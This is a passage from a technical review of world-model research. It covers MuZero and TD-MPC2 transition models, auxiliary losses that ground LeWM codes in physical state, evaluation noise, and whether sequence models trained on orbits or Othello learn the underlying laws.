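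Errors in the latent state did not always produce equally large errors in the predicted value. In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones and win by getting five in a row. MuZero's search in this game includes impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and continues past the end of the game. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended, so the latent state still held the result even though it no longer described a possible board.

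Search also averages many value estimates, which can cancel errors. Guei and colleagues averaged the values along predicted sequences of 1, 15 and 30 steps. In Go and Gomoku, these lengths match the average depth of the search tree after 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. In Go, averages over many steps had much smaller errors than single predictions, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the errors were consistently in one direction. However, they stayed within a limited range.

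The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that search can tolerate such errors. If the errors in the value estimates average out to zero, more simulations will still lead to the best action. A systematic bias like the one in Pong violates that condition. An equal bias for every action would be harmless, but a bias that favours one action can make even a very long search choose the wrong action.

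The last experiment varied the number of simulations used in search. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands, probably because a larger tree relies on predictions further into the future, where the models for these two games are least accurate.

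### Removing the parts that compensate

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests a transition model separately from the parts trained on the task. The model belongs to TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control that combines a MuZero-like loss with latent consistency. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained TD-MPC2 on three simple simulated tasks, giving some agents the physical state and others only camera images. They then measured what percentage of the variation in the encoder's codes the model could predict when it started from the beginning of an episode and received only the actions.

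The agents could earn high rewards despite scoring low on this measure. In a version of CartPole where the agent must first swing the pole up, a TD-MPC2 agent that saw the full state earned a reward of 878 and scored 83% for predictions 30 steps ahead. Another agent, which received a single image and the true velocities, earned 865 but scored only 5%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen transition model alone. The agents whose models predicted well did as well as before. The agents trained on images of CartPole and Pendulum, whose models had scores near zero, lost most of their advantage from training, and their rewards dropped sharply. The loss of the value network, which estimates rewards beyond the planning horizon, can't fully explain this drop, because the agents with accurate models also lost it and still performed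 well. On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough, the agents trained on images depended less on long predictions.

The connection between reward and prediction was also weak beyond these three tasks. For a single TD-MPC2 model trained on the physical states of 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step prediction score was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

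## Training latent world models to encode physical state

MuZero and TD-MPC2 have value and policy networks that can make up for a poor transition model. Some newer planning systems have neither and choose actions by comparing a predicted code with the code of a goal image. If the code leaves out an object, the planner can't take that object into account. In 2026, several research groups tried to prevent this with auxiliary losses that train the code to include measured physical quantities, such as object positions.

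### Planning by distance to a goal picture

Most of this work starts from LeWM, the model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LeWorldModel*. Its encoder turns a picture into a code of 192 numbers, and its transition model predicts the next code from recent codes and actions. Both parts learn together from recorded pictures and actions, without rewards, by minimising

‖T(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λ × SIGReg.

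LeWM trains with a latent-prediction loss and SIGReg, which guards against collapse by pushing the codes toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution. It uses no stop-gradient, decoder or second encoder.

The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The planner then searches for the actions that minimise ‖ẑ_H − E(o_goal)‖², the squared distance between the predicted final code and the goal's code. It draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through the transition model, keeps the best 30 and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After up to 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting plan, which covers 25 time steps, and plans again from a new picture.

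In Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials, averaged over three training runs. A linear probe could read the block's position almost perfectly (correlation 0.99) and its angle fairly well (0.90). In Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the probe could read the cube's position but almost nothing about its orientation (0.06). Adding a reconstruction loss lowered success on Push-T from 96% to 86%. Maes and colleagues suggest that this loss led the encoder to store visual details that don't matter for control.

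### Physical representation laziness

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found a simple task on which LeWM fails almost completely. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without touching the white one, so the latent code must contain both positions.

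The researchers compared the distance between the codes for many pairs of pictures with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent controls. The codes were well spread out, so SIGReg had prevented collapse, but they didn't reflect the red ball's position. Zhu and colleagues call this "physical representation laziness".

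Neither term of LeWM's loss requires the code to include information about the red ball. The white ball moves predictably and visits many positions, so codes that track only the white ball can be varied and easy to predict. The theorem of Yu and colleagues does not apply to LeWM, because it covers only differences that eventually show up in an auxiliary target, and LeWM has no such target.

The red ball's position also seems to be missing from the representation, not just encoded in a different form. A linear probe for it reached a correlation of only 0.16, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.06. Both types of probe recovered the white ball's position almost perfectly.

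### A head that predicts the objects' positions

To make the encoder represent the missing ball, Zhu and colleagues attached a small two-layer network, or head, that predicts each object's bounding box from the code. The bounding box bᵢ is the rectangle around object i, given by its centre, width and height. They discarded the head after training, so planning works as before.

Identical objects cause a difficulty. Suppose two identical balls are in cells 1 and 5 of the row. The lists (1, 5) and (5, 1) describe the same picture, so the head could incur an error just for choosing the wrong order. Predicting the sum of the positions avoids this, but balls in cells 2 and 4 have the same sum. Zhu and colleagues instead add up waves:

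y = Σᵢ [cos(Wᵀbᵢ), sin(Wᵀbᵢ)],

where W is a fixed matrix of frequencies. The order of the objects doesn't affect y, and different arrangements almost always give different values. With a single frequency of 1, for example, the cosine part is cos 1 + cos 5 = 0.82 for cells 1 and 5, but cos 2 + cos 4 = −1.07 for cells 2 and 4. The actual target has 18 numbers.

Each part of the model minimises a different sum:

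- transition model: latent-prediction loss + 0.1 × head error on the predicted next code
- encoder: the same sum + 0.1 × head error on the current code + 0.09 × SIGReg

The head itself learns only from the encoder's codes, because training it on predicted codes could make learning unstable.

Each cell in the table gives the result with the head first, then the result for plain LeWM. Planning success is for goals four or eight steps away. The correlations are between distances in the code and distances between positions.

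| Free balls | Success, 4 steps | Success, 8 steps | Correlation, controlled ball | Correlation, free balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% / 1.1% | 62.1% / 0.0% | 0.431 / −0.010 | 0.325 / 0.423 |
| 3 | 81.2% / 2.7% | 29.4% / 0.0% | 0.405 / −0.004 | 0.336 / 0.417 |
| 6 | 67.2% / 1.9% | 13.0% / 0.4% | 0.380 / 0.017 | 0.275 / 0.004 |

With one or three free balls, the head made the code track the controlled ball, though it tracked the free balls slightly less well. With six free balls, plain LeWM tracked neither the controlled ball nor the free ones.

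The Fourier target explains only a small part of the gain. With three free balls, a head that predicted the boxes as an ordinary list reached 76.8% success, compared with 81.2% for the Fourier version. The boxes came from the simulator, but they don't have to be exact. Success was still 75.9% when the box edges were shifted at random by about 1% of the image width.

The gains were much smaller on standard tasks, where plain LeWM already works. The success rate rose from 91.2% to 95.2% on Push-T, from 84.0% to 86.0% on Two Room (a navigation task), from 84.8% to 89.6% on Reacher (a two-jointed arm), and from 66.4% to 70.0% on Cube.

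On Reacher and Cube, the correlations stayed near zero: 0.008 with the head and 0.010 without it on Reacher, and 0.003 with it and 0.020 without it on Cube. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the head may improve the code in some other way, or that the model can solve these tasks without a strong physical representation. Their linear probe, though, could recover the cube's position with a correlation above 0.99 whether or not the model had trained with the head. The position was in the code but had little effect on the distance between two codes.

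### Grounding changes as well as states

Robots constantly record their own joint angles, so these are readily available as a training target. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in PSG-JEPA, a version of LeWM with two extra heads. The state head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from a single code. The transition head takes the codes of two pictures that are one, two or three frames apart and predicts how much each joint angle changed. Each head's error has a weight of 0.1 in the training loss.

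The second head predicts the change in joint angles between the two pictures, which has only one correct value. If it predicted the actions instead, the same pair of codes could have several correct answers, because several action sequences can lead from one pose to another.

PSG-JEPA's heads made the robot's state much easier to read from the model's codes. On Cube, a linear probe on these codes predicted the rotation of the robot's hand with a correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.11 for plain LeWM's codes.

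Yan and colleagues replaced LeWM's planning search with a small network that outputs an action given the current code and the goal's code. After five passes through the training data, this planner succeeded on 95.0% of Cube goals with PSG-JEPA's codes and 80.7% with LeWM's. LeWM's codes reached only 89.7% after 100 passes. PSG-JEPA's codes also helped when the researchers trained the encoder further as part of a robot controller. Success rose from 77.7% to 85.3% on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, and from 60.0% to 79.3% on three tasks with a real two-armed robot.

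Removing one head at a time showed that making the robot's state easier for a probe to read did little to improve planning. With only the state head, the average probe score rose from 0.68 to 0.93, but planning success only rose from 80.7% to 81.3%. With only the transition head, the probe score was 0.69 and success was 93.3%.

The choice of planner may explain this. The planner computes an action from two codes, and the transition head computes a very similar quantity from two codes, so training with that head prepares the encoder for use with the planner. The result therefore doesn't show that the transition head would help LeWM's original search, which only measures distances.

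### Supervising what decides success

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, kept the distance-based search and chose the targets based on the task's success test. In their stacking task, a trial succeeds if the cubes end up within 4 cm of their goal positions and the robot's hand within 2 cm of its own. But a linear probe recovered the hand's position from LeWM's codes with a median error of about 3.2 cm, which is too imprecise to reliably separate plans that succeed from plans that narrowly fail.

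Their auxiliary loss uses one linear head W for each quantity p in the success test:

λ × (‖W E(o) − p‖² + ‖W ẑ − p‖²),

where ẑ is the predicted code for the same picture. The planner compares a predicted code with an encoded one, so both have to hold the quantity in the same form. Using the same head for both enforces this. Supervising the hand reduced the probe's error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm.

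Hara and Suzuki tested models trained with and without the loss on the same 2,000 trials. Supervising every quantity in the success test raised success by 5.1 percentage points on stacking (from 30.1%), 3.5 on Push-T (from 91.5%) and 3.4 on Cube (from 68.5%). It made no significant difference (−0.6 points) on a fourth task, inserting a pod into a coffee machine, although supervising only the pod raised success by 3.9 points. Supervising quantities outside the success test, such as the hand position in Cube, had no significant effect.

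Supervising only some of the relevant quantities could hurt performance. The table shows the change in success rate on the stacking task, in percentage points. In about half the trials, the cubes are already in place and only the hand has to move, while in the others the robot has to carry a cube.

| Supervised quantity | All trials | Only the hand must move | A cube must be carried |
|---|---|---|---|
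| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

The loss had large effects, but they cancelled out in the average, so a designer who compared only the overall scores in the first two rows would miss them.

Supervising only the cubes made the hand's position easier to read than before, yet success fell in the trials that depended on the hand, so the harm did not come from losing information about the hand. In another experiment, Hara and Suzuki used V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder, with its weights frozen. Supervising the hand cut the error in reading its position from the predicted codes from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. They could not explain either result.

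### Supervising distances directly

One possible reason is that a linear head doesn't control how much a quantity counts in the planner's distance. Suppose one coordinate of the code stores the hand's position divided by 100. The head can multiply it by 100 and recover the position perfectly, but a one-unit difference in hand position adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance, so the planner would give hand position very little weight.

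Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, evaluate a loss from their earlier work that acts on the distances themselves. For many pairs of pictures, it compares the squared distance between the codes with the squared distance between the measured states, and adds

λ × (1 − correlation between the two distances)

to LeWM's loss. On Cube, this raised success from 67.7% to 74.6%. On four harder tasks, with two to four cubes or with a drawer, a window and buttons, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

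The state distance weights every measured variable equally, even irrelevant ones. To weight the variables automatically, Hu and colleagues train a separate network to infer the robot's action from the change in its state. Variables that help with this get a high weight. With default settings, this weighting added about one point on average. The largest gain was six points, on the task with the drawer and window.

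### Five more epochs did just as well

All these studies compare against a model trained without the extra loss. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, asked whether ordinary training could produce the same improvement. They took published LeWM models for three tasks and trained them for five more epochs (passes through the data). One version kept the original loss, while the other also had a head that predicted the measured state, with that head's loss weighted by 0.1. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

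Prediction error was measured in physical units. A decoder was trained to read the measured state from real codes, then frozen and applied to the model's predicted next codes. The table shows changes relative to the published models, with 95% intervals for planning success.

| Task | Extra training | Prediction error | Planning success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Room | Original loss | −93.1% | −0.7 (−4.2 to +3.1) |
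| Two Room | With state head | −91.8% | −0.4 (−3.6 to +2.9) |
| Push-T | Original loss | −39.7% | +4.9 (+1.1 to +8.9) |
| Push-T | With state head | −42.2% | +3.6 (−0.2 to +7.6) |
| Cube | Original loss | −0.3% | +1.1 (−4.7 to +6.7) |
| Cube | With state head | −1.0% | +2.0 (−2.2 to +6.0) |

The state head made no detectable difference to planning on any task. Prediction error on Two Room fell by more than 90% with the state head, but it also fell by that much in the control, which used ordinary training, so the reduction can't be attributed to the head. TreeQN's state-grounding loss had also failed to help on Seaquest.

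The results also show that lower prediction error does not reliably improve planning. On Two Room, prediction error almost disappeared, but planning did not improve. On Push-T, the first extra epoch of ordinary training lowered the error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more epochs lowered the error by a further 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved from the first epoch onward, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.01.

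On Push-T, when the block started in a region with little training data, success rose from 80% to 89% in the first epoch and then stopped rising, although prediction error kept falling.

A 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch. Training minimises the average error over recorded steps, but the planner needs the model to rank possible plans correctly, including plans unlike anything in the data. Cheung and He did not test why the two diverge in LeWM. Better ranking may not be enough to improve planning. Hara and Suzuki mixed the recorded solution to each stacking trial with 63 noisy copies and checked how often the model ranked the original in the top five. Plain LeWM did so in 50% of trials and the model with the strongest hand supervision in 85%, yet the supervised model's planning success was 1.3 points lower than plain LeWM's.

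The null result also has limits. Cheung and He started from trained models and used a low learning rate, so the head could do little to reorganise the code. They applied the head only to the encoder's codes, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Hara and Suzuki also supervised the predicted codes. On Cube, the 95% interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −4.0 to +5.1 points, which does not rule out a gain as large as Hara and Suzuki's.

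### Which gains exceed the noise

Cheung and He also measured how much the same model's score varies across evaluation seeds. The Cube model scored from 58% to 84%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. Push-T scores ranged from 84% to 96%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, and Two Room scores from 82% to 88%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

These figures are for 50-trial evaluations, so the 26-point threshold doesn't apply to every study. Averaging over more trials reduces the noise, and running both models on the same trials removes differences in difficulty. The table accounts for this.

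| Result | Gain (points) | Evaluation | Larger than evaluation noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, one free ball | 91.3 | 5 seeds × 200 trials | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, four standard tasks | 2.0 to 4.8 | 5 seeds × 50 trials | No |
| Yan and colleagues, Cube | 14.3 | 3 planner seeds × 200 goals | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues, LIBERO-Goal | 7.6 | 3 seeds × 500 trials | Borderline |
| Yan and colleagues, real robot | 19.3 | 150 trials | Yes |
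| Hara and Suzuki, three tasks | 3.4 to 5.1 | 2,000 paired trials | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, Cube, equal weights | 6.9 | 5 training seeds × 600 trials | Yes |

Cheung and He's figures allow a rough check of whether Zhu and colleagues' gains on the standard tasks exceed noise. Averaging over five evaluations divides the standard deviation by √5, and comparing two models multiplies it by √2. The expected noise in the difference is then about 8 points on Cube, 4 on Push-T and 2 on Two Room, against gains of 3.6, 4.0 and 2.0. For Reacher, which Cheung and He did not test, chance variation between trials alone gives about 3 points, against a gain of 4.8. None of the gains reaches twice the noise, but all four are positive, which is some evidence for a small benefit.

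Yan and colleagues' gain of 14.3 points on Cube is smaller than 26 points, but their planner doesn't use a random search, and its scores with PSG-JEPA varied by less than a point between seeds. The choice of 200 goals adds an uncertainty of about 3 points, which is much smaller than the gain. The gain on LIBERO-Goal is less certain because PSG-JEPA's results had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over only three seeds.

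Results also vary between training runs. Hara and Suzuki's main results come from one training run per model. When they trained one version of their stacking model with three different seeds, the gains were 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, although it was positive each time. Hu and colleagues' gain on Cube is the best supported in this respect because it averages five training runs whose scores differed by only about one point. Their gain of 0.7 points with three cubes is within the noise.

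The Push-T gains may also depend on how long the models trained. Zhu and colleagues gained 4.0 points there and Hara and Suzuki 3.5, but Cheung and He gained 4.9 just by training longer. The first two papers trained each of the models they compared for ten epochs, which is fair but doesn't show that the advantage would remain after longer training. The baselines also differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues' model with the head scored 95.2% on Push-T, slightly below the 96% that Maes and colleagues reported for plain LeWM.

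The case for supervising physical state is therefore strongest when the original encoding lacks something the task requires, as with the red ball. When plain LeWM already encodes the relevant positions, the gains are usually a few points and harder to distinguish from noise and the effect of extra training.

### Deep heads and shared targets

The design of the head affects whether the loss changes the code. Training can reduce the head's error by improving the encoder's codes or by teaching the head to decode the existing ones. On the row of cells, a flexible head can learn to decode the scrambled codes, so its error falls to zero and the codes stay scrambled. A linear head can't do this, so its error keeps pushing the encoder toward codes in the right order.

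Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they made the head slightly deeper and laziness began to return, so they kept the head as shallow as possible. Hara and Suzuki went further and used a linear head, because the planner measures straight-line distances between codes and can't apply a nonlinear decoder first.

The evaluation needs similar care, because a probe for an object's position will almost certainly improve if a head has trained the code to reveal that position. Cheung and He therefore treat such an improvement only as a check that the training worked. The same applies to Zhu and colleagues' probes for the balls' positions and Yan and colleagues' probe for the rotation of the robot's hand, since both quantities were training targets.

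Some probe targets overlap with the training targets in less obvious ways. Yan and colleagues point out that PSG-JEPA's codes also encode how fast the gripper opens or closes, which neither head predicted. But the state head learned to predict the gripper's state, and the difference between two successive states gives its speed. Zhu and colleagues' probe for the angle of the T-shaped block is a somewhat better test because their bounding boxes don't include an angle, although a box's width and height still depend on how the block is turned. The linear probe's correlation rose from 0.955 to 0.973.

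## Sequence models that predict well without the underlying law

Losses based on reward or latent prediction leave gaps because neither requires a model to learn everything the designer wants. A sequence model's main objective seems more demanding. It must predict the next item, such as the next word in a text or the next position of a planet. Even so, a model might do this almost perfectly without learning the rule behind the sequence, just as Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether sequence models progress from accurate prediction to the underlying law.

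### How the inductive bias probe works

An ordinary probe can find information that a model never uses. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The examples don't determine the answers for other inputs, so the model's predictions on those inputs show which solutions it tends to learn.

One of their test domains is a row of five cells. The model reads a list of moves (left, stay or right) that starts in cell 1, and it never sees the cell number. The probe has four steps:

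1. Choose a world model to test for, meaning a rule that assigns a state to every input. Here the state is the current cell.
2. Make a small dataset that is consistent with it. Label each state 0 or 1 at random, and give all sequences that end in the same state the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this for 100 datasets, each time starting from the original model.

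Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the label a fine-tuned copy predicts. Two scores compare pairs of sequences across all the datasets:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

"Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end in cell 3, so a model that generalises by cell always gives them the same label. It should give different labels to sequences that end in cells 2 and 3 in about half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues score both behaviours, rescaling so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary, because a model that labels every sequence 0 always gives sequences in the same state the same label but never distinguishes different states. The scores depend only on whether two states are equal, so they don't favour the intended code for the cells over a scrambled one.

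### Legal moves without the board

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the row and on Othello, a board game given to the networks only as a list of moves. Each network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the row and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, but the networks scored much lower on the probe.

| Network | Row: respects state | Row: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
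|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer did worst on the row task. The other four networks update a memory at each step, while a transformer can access every earlier item directly. In Othello, a transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network use the board more.

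The models seemed to group states partly by which moves are legal. Cells 2, 3 and 4 of the row allow the same three moves, and many different Othello boards have the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing Othello boards was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.62 for boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

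A code that merged cells 2, 3 and 4 could not predict which moves are legal beyond the next one, because moving right reaches the wall only from cell 4. A transformer can still use such a code because it can count all the earlier moves again at the next step.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the Othello board, such as which player has more pieces. Networks with better probe scores tended to answer more accurately, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.96 depending on the question. But training on moves helped every network on every question. It raised the transformer's accuracy on the piece-count question from 75% to 96%, so the transformer had learned a good deal that was useful for reading the board.

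### A force law that isn't gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each as a sequence of planet and sun positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a model could predict positions as tokens, as a language model predicts text. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

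In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe used labels that were linear functions of this state. It compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The training data came from 9,000 simulated systems. Finally, they ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. It returned

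F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂).

Predictions for four other samples of solar systems gave four other formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. With an oracle, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the method can find the law when a model's predictions follow it.

### Fine-tuning may damage what it measures

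Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the representation it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the transformer and trained a linear probe to predict the force from one of its later layers. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw input reached 0.45, and the fully fine-tuned transformer reached 0.05. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term and a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

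Internò and colleagues also looked at the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most. These neurons had lost some information about the planet's speed and distance but kept information about mass. The researchers blame narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning set they reproduced had the same mass. Narrow data can't fully explain the strange force laws, though, because the 9,000 systems Vafa and colleagues used for those laws had stars of varied mass.

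The two results are compatible. The force could be read approximately from the frozen model, with an average error of 24.5%, but the model did not rely on it when learning a new task from limited data. The first result is encouraging for a designer who wants to inspect the model, but one who plans to fine-tune it has more reason to worry about the second.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the design of the transformer and changed three things.

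**Output format.** Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. In the published orbit model, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. Computing a gravitational force requires accurate distances, which such a map can't provide. In a simpler test with sine waves, the quality of the map followed

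1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by having the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried representing positions as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced these weaker results to errors that build up when the model takes its own predictions as input. These errors often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target. With a moderate amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), the model learned to correct small errors and beat the best version with bins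 at every training set size.

**Context length.** The model still didn't represent forces precisely. Given the last 100 positions, it could fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues therefore let it see only the last two positions. For small time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

With only two positions available, the acceleration is the one thing the model still has to work out, and it is proportional to the force. Linear probes confirmed the change:

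| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The task loss is therefore lower for the Keplerian solution, so training for better prediction alone would not have led to the Newtonian one.

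The setting was also easier than the original because the sun never moved and always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues used probes to test for forces, but did not check whether the two-position model would learn a new physics task from a few examples.

### Built-in structure compared with auxiliary losses

Shortening the context makes the unwanted solution impossible, while an auxiliary loss only rewards a different one. Both methods require the designer to know something about the answer. Liu and colleagues had to know that two positions are enough, and a loss on a physical quantity requires labels for that quantity.

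In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on orbit models that kept the 7,000 bins. Their auxiliary loss trained the transformer to predict each body's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The simplest built-in change was to predict the planet's motion relative to its star. A stronger version added a small network that proposes the next move from the distance and relative motion of the two bodies. If the whole system is rotated, the proposed move rotates with it. They also tested a latent-prediction loss, which trained the model to predict how its hidden state for a body changes as that body moves.

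The table shows the squared error in position over 128 predicted steps, averaged over three training runs. The errors are in squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

| Model | No auxiliary loss | Angular-momentum loss | Latent-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 1.08 | 0.14 | – |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | – | 0.14 |
| Relative positions and pairwise network | 0.06 | – | 0.14 |

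The built-in pairwise network gave the best forecasts. Adding the latent-prediction loss made its forecasts worse, although the same loss helped the model that had only relative positions, so the benefits of the two kinds of structure don't simply add together.

The plain transformer's results varied widely between runs, but adding the angular-momentum loss lowered the error in all five runs, from an average of 0.86 to 0.14. Part of the benefit may come from the labels, which contain information about velocities and masses that the plain transformer never receives. When Christou and colleagues gave both versions velocities and masses as inputs, the loss lowered the error from 0.23 to 0.14 and helped in only three of five runs.

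Better forecasts did not clearly mean the model had learned about forces. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 25 force labels per orbit and measured how closely the predicted forces matched the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. The plain transformer scored 0.34. The model with relative positions and the latent-prediction loss scored highest, at 0.54, based on a single pretraining run. The angular-momentum loss gave mixed results over five runs.

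### Why many tasks can fix a representation

These experiments changed the network or the loss, whereas Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when the choice of training tasks is enough. In their theory, d hidden variables z₁, …, z_d, each either −1 or 1, generate the data, and the network's input is an invertible transformation of them. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, such as 0.5 + 0.5z₁z₂, and its degree is the number of variables in its longest product. The complexity of a solution is the degree of its representation plus the degrees of the output heads built on it. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the least complex solution that fits.

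With one task, computing the answer directly from the input is never more complex than computing it through a representation of the hidden variables, so there is no pressure on the network to form one. With many tasks, the heads can share a single representation, which can make each of them simpler. If the representation adds at most d² to the network's complexity and reduces the complexity of the i-th head by sᵢ, the net reduction is at least Σᵢ sᵢ − d². With enough such tasks, the network is therefore simpler with the shared representation than without it.

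That still doesn't determine which representation a model learns. Suppose there are two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 or −1. The true code (z₁, z₂) and the recoded version (z₁, z₁z₂) hold the same information, since multiplying the two parts of the second code gives z₂.

| Task | Degree on the true code | Degree on the recoded version |
|---|---|---|
| Output z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Output z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |
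| Random function of both | 2 | 2 |

Every code makes some tasks easy and others hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, they are equally hard on average under every invertible recoding, so they can't be used to identify the true variables.

The tie breaks when tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are more common. Suppose half the tasks are random functions of degree 1 in z₁ and z₂, and half are of degree 2. The heads have an average degree of 1.5 on the true code, but 2 on the recoded version. The main theorem extends this to any number of variables. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the representation with the lowest average head degree recovers every hidden variable, apart from their order and signs.

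The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- All variables are binary, every combination of the hidden variables can occur, and the observation determines them completely.
- The representation has exactly as many parts as there are hidden variables.
- There are infinitely many tasks, and the network solves each one perfectly.
- Tasks of every degree occur, including some of degree 1, for which the answer can be a hidden variable itself.
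- Training minimises total degree, and the network finds the same functions simple as the theory does.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the degree-1 tasks are often unnecessary. The last assumption matters more in practice, because they prove that a network biased toward a different kind of simplicity can learn a scrambled representation. In a small test, they replaced half of a transformer's activation functions with the identity or a square, which suit the equations of motion better. The modified transformer predicted thrown and colliding objects more accurately at speeds and sizes outside the training data.

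Zhang and colleagues describe next-token prediction as many tasks at once. That is plausible for text, where predicting the next word can require arithmetic in one place and geography in another. Predicting an orbit is nearly the same task every time, so the theory gives less reason to expect a model trained on orbits to find the masses and velocities.

### Training a transformer to carry its state

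Since a transformer can reread its whole input at each step, next-token training doesn't force it to keep a running summary. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a latent-prediction loss called NextLat to supply this pressure. Let hₜ be the transformer's final hidden state after t tokens. A small network T predicts the next hidden state from hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and the objective becomes

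next-token loss + λ₁ × error(T(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ × KL,

where KL measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from the predicted hidden state differ from those computed from the real one. The gradient stops at the real hidden state. T isn't needed after training.

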